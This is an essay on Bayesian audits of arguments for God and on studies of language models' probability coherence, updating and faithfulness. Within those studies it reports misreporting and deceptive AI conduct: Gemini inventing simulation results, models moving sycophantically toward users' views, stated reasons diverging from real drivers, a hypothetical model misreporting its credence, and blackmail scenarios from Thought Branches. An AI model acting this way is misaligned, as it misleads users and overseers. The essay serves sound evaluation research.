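In a debate with Collins about cosmic design, Paul Draper raised the objection of "understated evidence", which applies when someone counts a general fact that favours one side but leaves out more specific facts about it that favour the other. The factor they assign to the general fact may be correct, but their calculation is incomplete.

For example, suppose the fact that the universe permits life favours theism by a factor of 50. Suppose also that, given this fact, the other things we know about the universe are ten times as likely under naturalism, such as that nearly all of it is lifeless and that intelligent life took billions of years to appear. Together, the evidence favours theism by a factor of 5. Carrier accuses Adelstein of leaving out evidence of the second kind by ignoring how little of the universe is habitable. A naturalist can make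 the same mistake by counting suffering and leaving out how much joy people find in life, if the joy is more likely under theism.

A common reply is that theism never implied a small or young universe. In an exchange that Manley discusses, the philosopher Gary Gutting said that some versions of theism don't require the universe to be any particular size. Manley compares this with a defence of extrasensory perception. When people who claim to have it fail in the laboratory, defenders may say that it doesn't work under experimental conditions. That version of the hypothesis predicts the failures perfectly, but it was only a small part of what anyone would have expected of extrasensory perception beforehand, so the failures still count against extrasensory perception in general.

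Manley also applies the goose principle here. Many early theists believed that the heavens revolved around the earth in perfect circles, and took this as evidence of a designer. If they were right, the discovery that the heavens don't revolve around the earth must count against a designer at least a little, though the principle doesn't show how much.

No audit can list every detail, so whoever chooses the details could tilt the result either way. An auditor can limit this by asking the model, for each general fact, to name the known detail that most favours the other side and to give that detail's factor conditional on the general fact.

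### Thirteen witnesses

The most extreme numbers in this area come from testimony. In *The Argument from Miracles* (2009), Timothy and Lydia McGrew calculate how strongly three historical facts support the claim that Jesus rose from the dead. They assume that the gospels and Acts are generally reliable about ordinary matters and accurately record the disciples' claims about miraculous ones.

The first fact is that several women reported an empty tomb and said they had seen Jesus alive, which gets a factor of 100. The second is that thirteen men, the twelve apostles and Jesus's brother James, said the same and were willing to die for it. The McGrews give each man a factor of 1,000 and multiply to get 10³⁹. The third is the conversion of Paul, who had persecuted Christians, which gets another 1,000. The product is

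$$10^2 \times 10^{39} \times 10^3 = 10^{44}$$

This would raise a prior of 10⁻⁴⁰ to more than 99.99%. The McGrews haven't set a prior for the resurrection, so they claim only that the evidence strongly favours it, not that its probability is this high.

Almost all of the total comes from treating the thirteen men as independent, and the McGrews concede that this assumption "almost certainly breaks down". The men knew one another and had plenty of time to talk. But the McGrews argue that the dependence makes the evidence stronger, as with the rival birdwatcher. News that one witness had died for the claim would normally frighten the others into dropping it, especially if they knew it was false. Liars facing execution could also do little to encourage one another. If the men did keep up one another's courage, the McGrews argue, the best explanation is that each had seen Jesus for himself.

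This is a reasonable argument against a deliberate conspiracy. *Was the Resurrection a Conspiracy? (2025)* develops the same idea in a mathematical model that accounts for how many people claimed to be witnesses and how long they kept to their story. But the model addresses only whether they were sincere, and sincere people can share a mistake.

A single shared cause limits the combined factor, however many witnesses there are. Suppose Jesus did not rise, and there is a probability s that something else happened which would have produced all the testimony just as reliably as a resurrection. The probability of the testimony without a resurrection is then at least s times its probability with one, so

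$$\text{combined factor} \le \frac{1}{s}$$

The McGrews describe such a cause, in which God sent the disciples visions indistinguishable from meeting a living man. They put its probability, if Jesus did not rise, at less than 0.001. If it were exactly 0.001, the thirteen men together would provide a factor of at most 1,000, the same as one man alone. To keep 10³⁹, the McGrews would have to show that every such cause has a probability below about 10⁻³⁹. They call the most troublesome ones negligible, but even a cause with a probability of one in a trillion, which is negligible for most purposes, would cut the factor to a trillion.

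That would remain very strong evidence. A more serious limit comes from the assumption about the texts. Historians have only a set of documents. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that stories like these would have grown up in the early church without a resurrection, the documents can't favour the resurrection by a factor of more than about 1,000. The McGrews defend their assumption, but admit that readers learn little from the calculation if it is false. In a 2025 addendum, they also withdraw their endorsement of a survey of scholarly opinion by Gary Habermas. They now doubt that most sceptical scholars accept that the disciples testified as tradition holds, though they say their argument doesn't depend on this.

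Carrier criticises a similar argument by the philosopher Daniel Bonevac. He agrees that testimony could in principle establish a miracle, but denies that this one had multiple independent witnesses.

### Dwindling probabilities

The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga thinks the historical case for Christianity is weak for a different reason. As the McGrews describe his argument, he starts with a probability of at least 0.9 that God exists. He multiplies this by the probability that God would want to reveal himself, then by the probabilities of four further steps, including the resurrection, that lead to the central teachings of Christianity. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The result is a little over 0.21, even with estimates he considers generous.

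The McGrews answer that Plantinga set the probability of God's existence without looking at the evidence for the resurrection. If that evidence is strong, it also raises the probability that God exists, so the 0.9 is not an upper limit. On their view, Plantinga's mistake is leaving out some of the evidence, which is the opposite of counting it twice.

Thomas Crisp tried to repair the objection. Lydia McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, reports that Crisp accepts the point about new evidence but doubts that it makes much difference. The resurrection, understood as a supernatural act, can't be more probable than the existence of some supernatural being, which Crisp puts at not much above 0.5 on other evidence. He thinks the evidence for the resurrection hardly favours the bare claim that some god exists, because that claim implies almost nothing about what the god would do.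 Even a generous Bayes factor of 2 would raise 0.5 only to 0.67, which would then be the upper limit on the probability of the resurrection.

McGrew replies with an example. A woman who has never heard of Croatia receives an email from a Croatian who wants to discuss philosophy. She has no idea how likely Croatians are to send such emails, but she can reasonably conclude that Croatians exist. The email may have been improbable even if they do, but it would have been far more improbable if they didn't, and the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of those two probabilities.

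McGrew is right that Crisp can't determine the ratio by pointing out how little is known about one side of it. But the example is persuasive because people know from experience that strangers rarely invent a country. People don't agree on how often a small religious group would report a resurrection that hadn't happened, so the size of the factor still depends on the probability of a shared natural cause.

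The exchange suggests that audits should count each piece of evidence only once, even though evidence for either God or the resurrection can raise the probability of the other. Suppose theism starts at 50% and the testimony for the resurrection raises it to 67%. A model that used the 67% to set a new prior for the resurrection, then counted the same testimony again, could raise theism to 80% without learning anything new.

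The McGrews also describe a way to spot such overlaps. If we knew for certain whether Jesus rose, Peter's testimony that he did would add nothing to the case for God. The testimony therefore bears on God's existence only through the resurrection, and a list that gave separate factors to the resurrection and to Peter's testimony would count the testimony twice.

### How a list causes the error and helps to find it

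An itemised audit encourages double counting because each line has its own number and the numbers are then multiplied together. A language model can also easily produce many versions of one argument. If ten restatements of one point each get a factor of 2, the combined factor is 1,024, which raises a prior of 1% to 91%. Counted once, the point would raise it only to 2%.

Real lists contain less obvious overlaps. Unwin, for instance, gives a factor of 2 to answered prayers and another 2 to religious experience, although a believer's feeling that God answered a prayer could count as evidence of both. If the two overlapped completely, counting them once would lower Unwin's final probability from 67% to 50%.

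A model that answers in prose can make the same mistake, but readers are unlikely to find it. If the model lists its factors, an auditor can ask in a fresh conversation for one factor that covers two of the lines together, and compare it with the product of the separate factors. In the invented design example, the separate factors were 500 and 1,000, and the joint factor should be 1,000. An auditor who got that answer would know that the product of 500,000 was wrong. The auditor can also reverse the list and ask for each factor given the lines above it. The individual factors may change, but their product should stay about the same.

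### Whether models discount repeated evidence

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports the most precise test of whether models can avoid double counting. The researchers invented 2,976 small worlds, each with a hidden fact that was either true or false. Two sources issued three reports each, and each report had a 65% chance of being correct. The dependence between reports from the same source ranged from 0 (independent) to 1 (exact copies). The models were told the prior and exactly how the reports arose, so every case had a single correct probability.

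The table shows the weight the models gave to three agreeing reports from one source at the two middle levels of dependence. A weight of 1 equals one independent report.

| Dependence | Correct weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.78 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was as accurate as Opus. Haiku overcounted the evidence at every level, and when the three reports were exact copies, it gave them a weight of 2.91, almost as if they were independent. Luna mostly stayed close to the prior. Only Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, so the study can't show whether their accuracy came from the reasoning or from being more capable models.

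Shao and colleagues also tested a remedy, an instruction to count only the first report from each source. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases and became less accurate. Their mean squared error rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 20 percentage points. The same instruction made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies and less accurate when they were independent. With a milder note that warned against counting too much or too little, Opus and Sol were almost exactly right.

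This suggests that an audit risks losing information if it tells a model to ignore all related evidence. Fine-tuning and consciousness both feature in design arguments, but a model that counted only fine-tuning would miss anything consciousness adds. The audit can avoid this by asking how much consciousness adds given fine-tuning.

Models may also rely on how a prompt describes its sources. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that most of the models it tested were sensitive to some forms of dependence between sources. But it also found that a claim about where a message came from changed the message's weight, even when nothing in the conversation confirmed the claim. A user might therefore get a larger factor just by describing the thirteen disciples as independent witnesses.

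In Shao and colleagues' test, the models had exact information about how strongly the reports depended on one another. Nobody has that information about the arguments for God, and there seems to be no published test of whether models can detect overlaps between those arguments on their own. A researcher could ask a model, in separate conversations, for the Bayes factors of fine-tuning alone, of life alone and of both together, and then repeat the questions with one argument split into several differently worded versions. If the model avoids double counting, its joint factor should account for the overlap, and its total should stay the same however many versions the researcher lists.

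## Whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent

Anyone can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent, which is especially useful on questions that no outcome will ever settle. Nobody can say whether a credence of 0.11 in theism is accurate, but if it is inconsistent with the model's other credences, at least one of the numbers is wrong, whether or not theism is true.

Suppose again that a model gives 0.3 to "God exists" and 0.6 to "God does not exist". Raising both numbers by 0.05 would make them add up to 1. The table shows the Brier score of each pair if God exists and if God does not exist.

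| Stated pair | If God exists | If God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.4250 | 0.1250 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.4225 | 0.1225 |

The corrected pair scores slightly better whether or not God exists, so there is reason to prefer it without knowing which is true. Every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever the truth is.

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths reported in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people do. Later studies have looked at what reduces or increases this inconsistency.

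### Separate conversations and single ones

*From Prompts to Posteriors*, by Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal, tests whether the probabilities stated by three models follow three rules of probability, which cover negations, narrower and broader claims, and reworded questions. The models gave probabilities in 30 forecasting scenarios, ten for each rule. When each question came in a new conversation, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule.

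Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbass by a certain date, and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of it. It gave 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% to a death toll that would "reach four figures".

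Those errors are large, but the violation rate may make the models look worse than they are. Filbry and colleagues counted any discrepancy as a violation, however small, and used a setting that makes answers vary somewhat at random. In one of their supposedly equivalent pairs, one question is whether courts will "block" some restrictions on postal voting and the other is whether courts will "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block restrictions without striking them down. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the standard matters, since at most 0.21% of the sets of probabilities in its tests were exactly coherent, but most needed only modest changes to become so.

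Filbry and colleagues then asked the related questions within one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, broke a rule in only one of the 30 scenarios.

This improvement within a single conversation may show only that the model can make its numbers agree, not that it held them beforehand. A model that has just put the chance of a blockade at 35% can subtract to get 65% for no blockade. But in a new conversation, Gemini put the chance of no blockade at 88%. If that question had come first, subtraction would have given a 12% chance of a blockade. Either conversation would look consistent, although the stated chance of a blockade would be nearly three times as high in one as in the other.

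Working out numbers on the spot isn't necessarily dishonest. People do the same with questions they have never thought about, and considering related claims together may lead to better answers. But an auditor can find out how much the model is improvising by repeating the whole audit in new conversations and asking for the posterior first in some of them. If the credences are consistent within each run but the prior for theism varies from 0.02 to 0.4 between runs, the model is producing a new set each time.

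### The largest guaranteed profit

A count of violations treats a gap of one percentage point like a gap of 20. Andrews and Sarkar instead measure how much money a bettor could be certain to make from a model's stated probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability the model gives to claim i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 if it is false. The bettor stakes bᵢ on each claim, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The measure is

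$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j, and the minimum is the profit in the worst outcome. The maximum is the largest worst-case profit that any set of bets can achieve with total stakes of at most 1. A computer can solve this exactly by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best choice under linear limits.

If a model's credences in God's existence and non-existence are 0.3 and 0.6, the best plan for someone betting against it is to buy half a ticket on each. The two halves cost 0.45 together and pay 0.50 in either case, for a guaranteed profit of 0.05. Raising each credence by the same amount, 0.05, makes the pair coherent. Andrews and Sarkar show that the guaranteed profit from the best plan always equals the largest change made to any one probability when the credences are made coherent in the way that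 keeps that change as small as possible.

In one study, 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, forecast the next day's return on a stock. Each model answered 14 related questions, in separate sessions, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent: the average profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its stated probabilities was about 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at about 0.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though accuracy differed much less between models than coherence did.

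GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so chance explains little of its inconsistency. Because stable answers can still be inconsistent with each other, repeating an audit can't by itself establish that a model's stated probabilities are coherent.

Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B's stated probabilities less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the user such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a comment that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest effects came from two remarks, one in which the user felt optimistic about the stock and one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Even if optimism is weak evidence about the stock, a model that takes it into account should adjust all the related probabilities so that they remain consistent.

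Some of their other results bear on the design of an audit:

- Telling the model to follow a forecasting procedure, which began with counting past returns, made it much less coherent. Giving it the finished counts made it more coherent. Prescribing steps, as an audit does, doesn't guarantee consistent answers.
- Asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all the inconsistency.
- Adding questions that linked two stocks or several days increased it. Claims about God also have many logical links, since God can't have raised Jesus from the dead without existing.
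- For returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day. Nobody had to wait for the outcomes to calculate this.

All these forecasts concern stock returns, and the wording experiments used only one model, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other subjects.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability, under which the probability of a claim must equal the average of its probabilities under each possible background condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. The most coherent model was about 4.5 times as coherent as the least. Persistent inconsistencies were tied to particular questions and often signalled a wrong answer, but they were unrelated to how long the model reasoned.

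An auditor could apply the law of total probability to suffering. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 that God, if real, would want a world that looks indifferent to its inhabitants. It gives the world's suffering a probability of 0.5 if God exists and wants such a world, and 0.01 if God exists and does not. The probability of the suffering under theism must then be 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.059. If the model gives 0.3 when asked for this probability directly, at least one of its four numbers is wrong.

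### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule also requires a model's credence to move as far as its own likelihoods imply. Imran and colleagues tested this on language models that had been trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. In one example, a person's favourite author was either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence was that they preferred reading "social observers". The researchers calculated the model's prior, likelihoods and posterior from its token probabilities, using a separate run for each.

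For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, they compared

$$\text{expected update} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

with

$$\text{observed update} = \log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The expected update is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, and the observed update is the change in the logarithm of the odds. The two are equal if a model follows Bayes' rule. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 cases. It ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested, which has about 15 billion parameters. The coefficient rose with the logarithm of model size (a correlation of 0.906), and models with higher coefficients also did better on four of six standard tests of ability.

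A correlation shows whether stronger evidence produces larger updates, but not whether the updates are large enough. A model whose observed updates were always half the expected ones would have a correlation of 1. The models all updated too little. For the largest Qwen 2.5, the observed updates were about 0.48 times the expected ones, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 3. Measuring the gap between observed and expected updates has a worse flaw, as Imran and colleagues point out. If a model gave every possible word the same probability, its expected and observed updates would both be zero, so there would be no gap.

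Newer models that reason before answering do much better, at least when the problem supplies the numbers. Filbry and colleagues invented proteins and told the models the prior and exactly how each measurement arose. In one case, the correct probabilities for two proteins after the measurement were 97% and 3%, a ratio of 29 before rounding. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B answered 64% and 36%, a ratio of only 1.8. With reasoning, it gave the exact answer, and reasoning models in general were almost exact on problems this simple. Gemma with reasoning also stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers in a guessing game where the correct posterior depended on the model's own likelihoods, as it would in an audit.

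Gemini 2.5 Pro failed differently on harder problems. When a calculation had no exact solution, it described a simulation it could not run and made up the results. It gave one protein a probability of 85% when the correct figure was 26%. Once it could run code, it wrote a proper simulation and came within two percentage points of the correct figure for every protein. An audit about God needs only simple multiplication, which current reasoning models can do, but the model has to invent the likelihoods because no problem statement supplies them.

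*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test that needs no likelihoods. A rational prior already accounts for the evidence that might turn up, so the prior alone should not predict whether the credence will rise or fall. If a model's high credences tend to rise after it considers the evidence, and its low ones tend to fall, it is probably interpreting the evidence to fit its prior. The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in credence from the prior, and a positive slope indicates this entrenchment. An auditor could calculate the score over many religious claims without knowing which are true.

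### How far a user's opinion moves the answer

A user's opinion can be evidence, because people often have information that a model lacks. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore defines factual sycophancy as moving towards a user's belief more than that belief justifies as evidence. One user's belief in God should hardly affect a model's credence, because the model already has the information that billions of people believe and many others don't.

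In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to someone's opinion. They asked models to predict how conversations would end, judge whether actions were moral, and say whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture. Each model gave its posterior on the evidence alone, again after hearing that a named third person believed one answer, and again after hearing that the user believed it.

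Attributing the opinion to the user instead of the third person multiplied the odds of the favoured answer by an average of about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 for Mistral 7B and 3.2 for Llama 3.2 1B (taking the paper's logarithms as natural ones). A probability of 50% would therefore rise to 52%, 59% or 76%, respectively. Some of this could be reasonable if users tend to know more about their own questions than strangers do, but that seems unlikely to apply to whether an action is moral.

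Atwell and colleagues also calculated the posterior implied by each model's own prior and likelihoods. Before the user offered an opinion, the models' stated posteriors already typically differed from it by 20 to 45 percentage points. Adding the user's opinion increased the error when a model had updated too much and reduced it when the model had updated too little. For GPT-4o mini, the error rose or fell by about 10 points. Sycophancy can thus bring a model closer to Bayes' rule by accident, which would register as an improvement on a test of consistency alone.

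Training Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers had mixed results. The extra influence of the user's opinion over a third person's fell from a factor of 3.2 to 1.1, mostly because the model began deferring to the third person too. The third person's opinion had made almost no difference before training, but afterward it nearly doubled the odds. The total effect of the user's opinion fell only from a factor of 3.2 to 2.2.

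These models are small or old, so newer ones may behave differently. The comparison with a third person would still be useful in an audit about God. If a model's factor for suffering changes when the user claims to be a Christian, the auditor can check whether it changes as much when the user mentions a Christian friend.

### Wording, format and order

Models also respond to how a user presents the evidence. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short scene, a claim about it and a further sentence that made the claim more or less likely. The sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In all 15 set-ups, the models' probabilities moved in the right direction on average, and in 13 of them hearsay moved the probabilities 2 to 9 percentage points less. GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities moved by an average of 25 points with the first wording and 20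 with the second.

Discounting hearsay makes sense, and Jhang had no correct figures for how far the probabilities should move. But hearsay also made GPT-6.1 Sol move its probabilities in the wrong direction more often, in 12% of cases instead of 9%, which is harder to defend. A weak report that something happened should normally support the same conclusion as the fact itself, only less strongly. An audit might therefore get different Bayes factors for "the constants permit life only within a narrow range" and "physicists say that the constants permit life only within a narrow range".

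Jhang also compared asking for one probability with asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them. The averages were less extreme, with the share of answers at or below 5%, or at or above 95%, falling from 25% to 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 42% to 5% for the much smaller OLMo-2 7B. They also moved less in response to evidence, especially for OLMo-2, where the mean movement fell from 20 points to 6. Making answers less extreme could distort a low prior for theism, since a move from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five.

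The order of the questions matters too. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people with two models on questions about gender stereotypes, such as whether a pilot is a man. Asking for likelihoods before the prior and posterior changed the models' stated probabilities but not the people's. An auditor who wants a prior for theism should therefore ask for it before the model discusses fine-tuning or suffering.

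### The nearest tests to questions about God

None of these experiments on coherence or updating asked about God. Jhang removed items about people's religion and other protected characteristics, partly because GPT-6.1 Sol had refused to answer such items in a trial run. Atwell and colleagues' moral judgements are the closest to metaphysical questions in one respect, since they have no agreed answers. No published study appears to have tested whether models' probabilities for metaphysical claims are coherent.

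In another part of Guan's experiment with the two river forecasters, some models did update on such claims. Five models rated real religious claims, including some about God and the afterlife, which started between 27 and 45 on a scale of 0 to 100. In three models, it made almost no difference which forecaster endorsed a claim. Ratings were 10.7 points higher in GPT-5 and 31.5 points higher in DeepSeek when the better forecaster endorsed a claim than when the worse one did. If the 31.5-point difference were between 35% and 66.5%, it would correspond to a Bayes factor of about 3.7, which is a lot of weight to give to skill at predicting water levels when judging a religious claim.

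Guan's results don't show whether DeepSeek was inconsistent, because that depends on how relevant it rates the forecasting talent. A researcher could ask it, in a separate conversation, how much more likely a good river forecaster is to be right about the afterlife. If it answered "no more likely", its updates would conflict with that answer, whatever the truth about the afterlife.

### Consistent numbers can be absurd or insincere

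A model could pass every test of coherence, so that no one could make a Dutch book against it, and still have ridiculous credences. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.90 to the claim that exactly 333 gods made the universe, 0.06 to the claim that one god did, and 0.04 to there being no gods. It also says that physical constants that permit life have a probability of 0.5 whether there are 333 gods or one, and 0.05 if there are none. After taking the constants into account, it reports 0.934, 0.062 and 0.004, as Bayes' rule requires, so the evidence has made it more confident in the 333 gods.

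Coherence does not guarantee sincerity either. A model whose internal state strongly favours naturalism could give a religious user a prior for theism of 0.5, a combined Bayes factor of 3 and a posterior of 0.75. The arithmetic is correct, but the model would be misreporting its credence.

A sincere model may be incoherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent, as most people probably do. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) says that incoherent reports mean either that the underlying beliefs break the rules of probability or that the reports don't convey those beliefs faithfully, but the numbers alone don't show which.

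We can't be sure what a model believes even when its behaviour closely follows Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied a model trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant that recommends flights. The model made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant 84% of the time. But different beliefs about a traveller's preferences can lead to the same recommendation, so the researchers had to examine the model's internal activations to find out which beliefs it held.

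## Whether the stated numbers drive the answer

Even a perfectly consistent audit is unfaithful if the model reached its conclusion about God first and then generated numbers to fit it. In the same way, a hiring panel can pick a candidate first and then fill in a scorecard whose scores add up.

*LIFT* (2025) defines faithfulness in a way that researchers can test: reasoning is faithful if the answer causally depends on its steps. To check one step, they alter it and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes:

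$$\text{faithfulness of step } i = \log p(a\mid q, r) - \log p(a\mid q, r^{(i)})$$

Here q is the question, a is the answer, r is the original reasoning, and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same reasoning with step i altered. A score of zero means the step made no difference to the answer. For an audit, the answer should change by the amount that the stated numbers imply, which is a higher standard than a nonzero score.

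### Removing evidence and planting it

Sarfati and colleagues altered the evidence instead of the reasoning. They mostly used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast. It typically reads five news articles about a question, such as which court will hold a certain hearing. It then reasons in writing and gives an answer, along with a probability that the answer is right.

The researchers removed one article at a time, which gave them 1,303 comparisons across 354 questions. In 460 of these, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of the 460, or 23%, the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it does between two runs on the same prompt. Overall, the size of the change in the reasoning correlated only weakly with the size of the change in the forecast (rank correlation 0.22).

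The 23% figure is rough, because a model's reasoning can lose one decisive sentence while the rest of its wording stays the same, and an average of three sampled answers can shift by five points by chance. Even so, the result is grounds for caution when reading a model's reasoning to find out which evidence mattered.

The researchers also tested planted evidence by adding one misleading article, written by another model, to each of 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81% of the questions, and mentioned but resisted it on 15%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on 12 questions, or 2.9% of those where the article swayed it. Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing the 2.9% directly with the 23%, because the two figures have different denominators. The tasks also differ, since a model can cite an article it has been given but has nothing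 to cite when an article is missing. An audit may therefore reveal the influence of arguments on its list better than the influence of anything the list omits.

Changes in a probe's estimate of whether the answer was correct tracked changes in the forecast more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.57 and the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning gave no sign of the change, the direction still matched 79% of the time. The 0.57 covers both removed and planted articles, while the 0.22 covers only removals, so the probe's advantage may be smaller than it looks. The probe also shows only that something inside the model changed, not which argument was responsible.

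### Answers settled before the reasoning

With a larger forecaster, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, Sarfati and colleagues left the reasoning section blank and forced an immediate answer. That answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets of questions from another source. The model's confidence hardly depended on reasoning, since its average confidence in each question with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set.

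Reasoning still raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on that set, but it mostly strengthened the answer the model already favoured. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and strengthened it 72% of the time.

An early answer doesn't prove that the reasons given later are false. A doctor may recognise measles at a glance and then correctly list the signs that gave it away. But the doctor would have given the same list after guessing measles because the clinic was known for it, so a reader can't tell from the list alone whether the signs led to the diagnosis.

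In other tasks, more of the decision happens during the reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a model that had to cross a small grid, collect a key and unlock a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. On average, the move it eventually made had a probability of 0.35 early in the reasoning and 0.92 near the end. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, so much of the written deliberation came after the decision. Where the researchers could identify when the model wrote down its decision, the preference had nearly always settled before then, typically 523 tokens earlier.

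If a model's credence in God is more like the forecasts than the grid moves, the prior and six Bayes factors it states would mostly explain an answer it already had. An auditor can check for this by asking for the posterior alone, with no room for reasoning, and comparing it with the posterior from a full audit. A match wouldn't be conclusive, for the same reason as with the doctor.

### Editing what a model has written

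Written reasoning can also control a model's next move, even when it doesn't reflect what came before. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the reasoning from a different decision, its forced move followed that reasoning.

The closest published test of editing a stated number uses math problems. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four small open models solve problems step by step and state their confidence after each step. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then found the first mistake in each solution. At that step, the models' average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%, so their stated confidence barely reflected the mistake.

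Theron then rewrote the confidence at the faulty step and let the models continue. With 10% in place of 95%, they reached the right answer more often, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model. But the same edit after a correct step made them abandon good work and cut their success rate by up to 22.8 points. The stated confidence strongly affected what the models did next, even though the numbers they produced themselves were a very poor guide to their errors.

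A prior for theism might behave the same way. The model could make up a prior on the spot and calculate the posterior from it, even though the prior doesn't reflect any credence the model had before the audit. The prior would then pass a test of causal dependence but still be a poor guide to what the model would say in another conversation.

The effect of an edit also depends on who writes it. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined models' reasoning in scenarios where they could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences researchers wrote had little effect, and models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Alternative sentences generated by the model itself had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail or whistleblowing completely. An auditor who types a new prior into a model's reasoning could therefore underestimate how much the prior affects the answer.

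### Stated probabilities and decisions

If a model uses the probability it states, its decisions should depend on it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tested this on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

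The first test checks whether a model's decisions contain information missing from its stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them, and those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest. The decisions then reflect something that the 30% left out. All 16 combinations of model and condition showed some missing information. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the squared error in predicting the illness by only about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama.

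The second test is whether decisions shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, and the other six fell in between. The paper describes passing both tests as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving that the model holds the belief. A sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

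Only the second test could apply to theism, but few decisions clearly depend on whether God exists. A model might advise a grieving believer to pray because prayer comforts them, whatever its credence in theism.

### Stated reasons and choices

Auditors also ask the model which evidence mattered most. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* compared models' answers to such questions with their choices. Models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The researchers estimated how much weight each language model gave to each attribute by fitting a simple statistical model to its earlier choices.

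The statistical model predicted 80.4% of new choices correctly, so the choices followed a pattern. But the attribute that a language model named as most important matched the one the statistical model identified only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches occurred when two attributes had similar weights. In the quarter of cases with the clearest leading attribute, the language model's answer still differed from the statistical model's 11% of the time.

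The researchers then examined 314 mismatches by deleting attributes from the descriptions. Deleting the attribute the statistical model had identified changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the language model had named. The stated reason usually had some influence, but often it was not the main reason for the choice.

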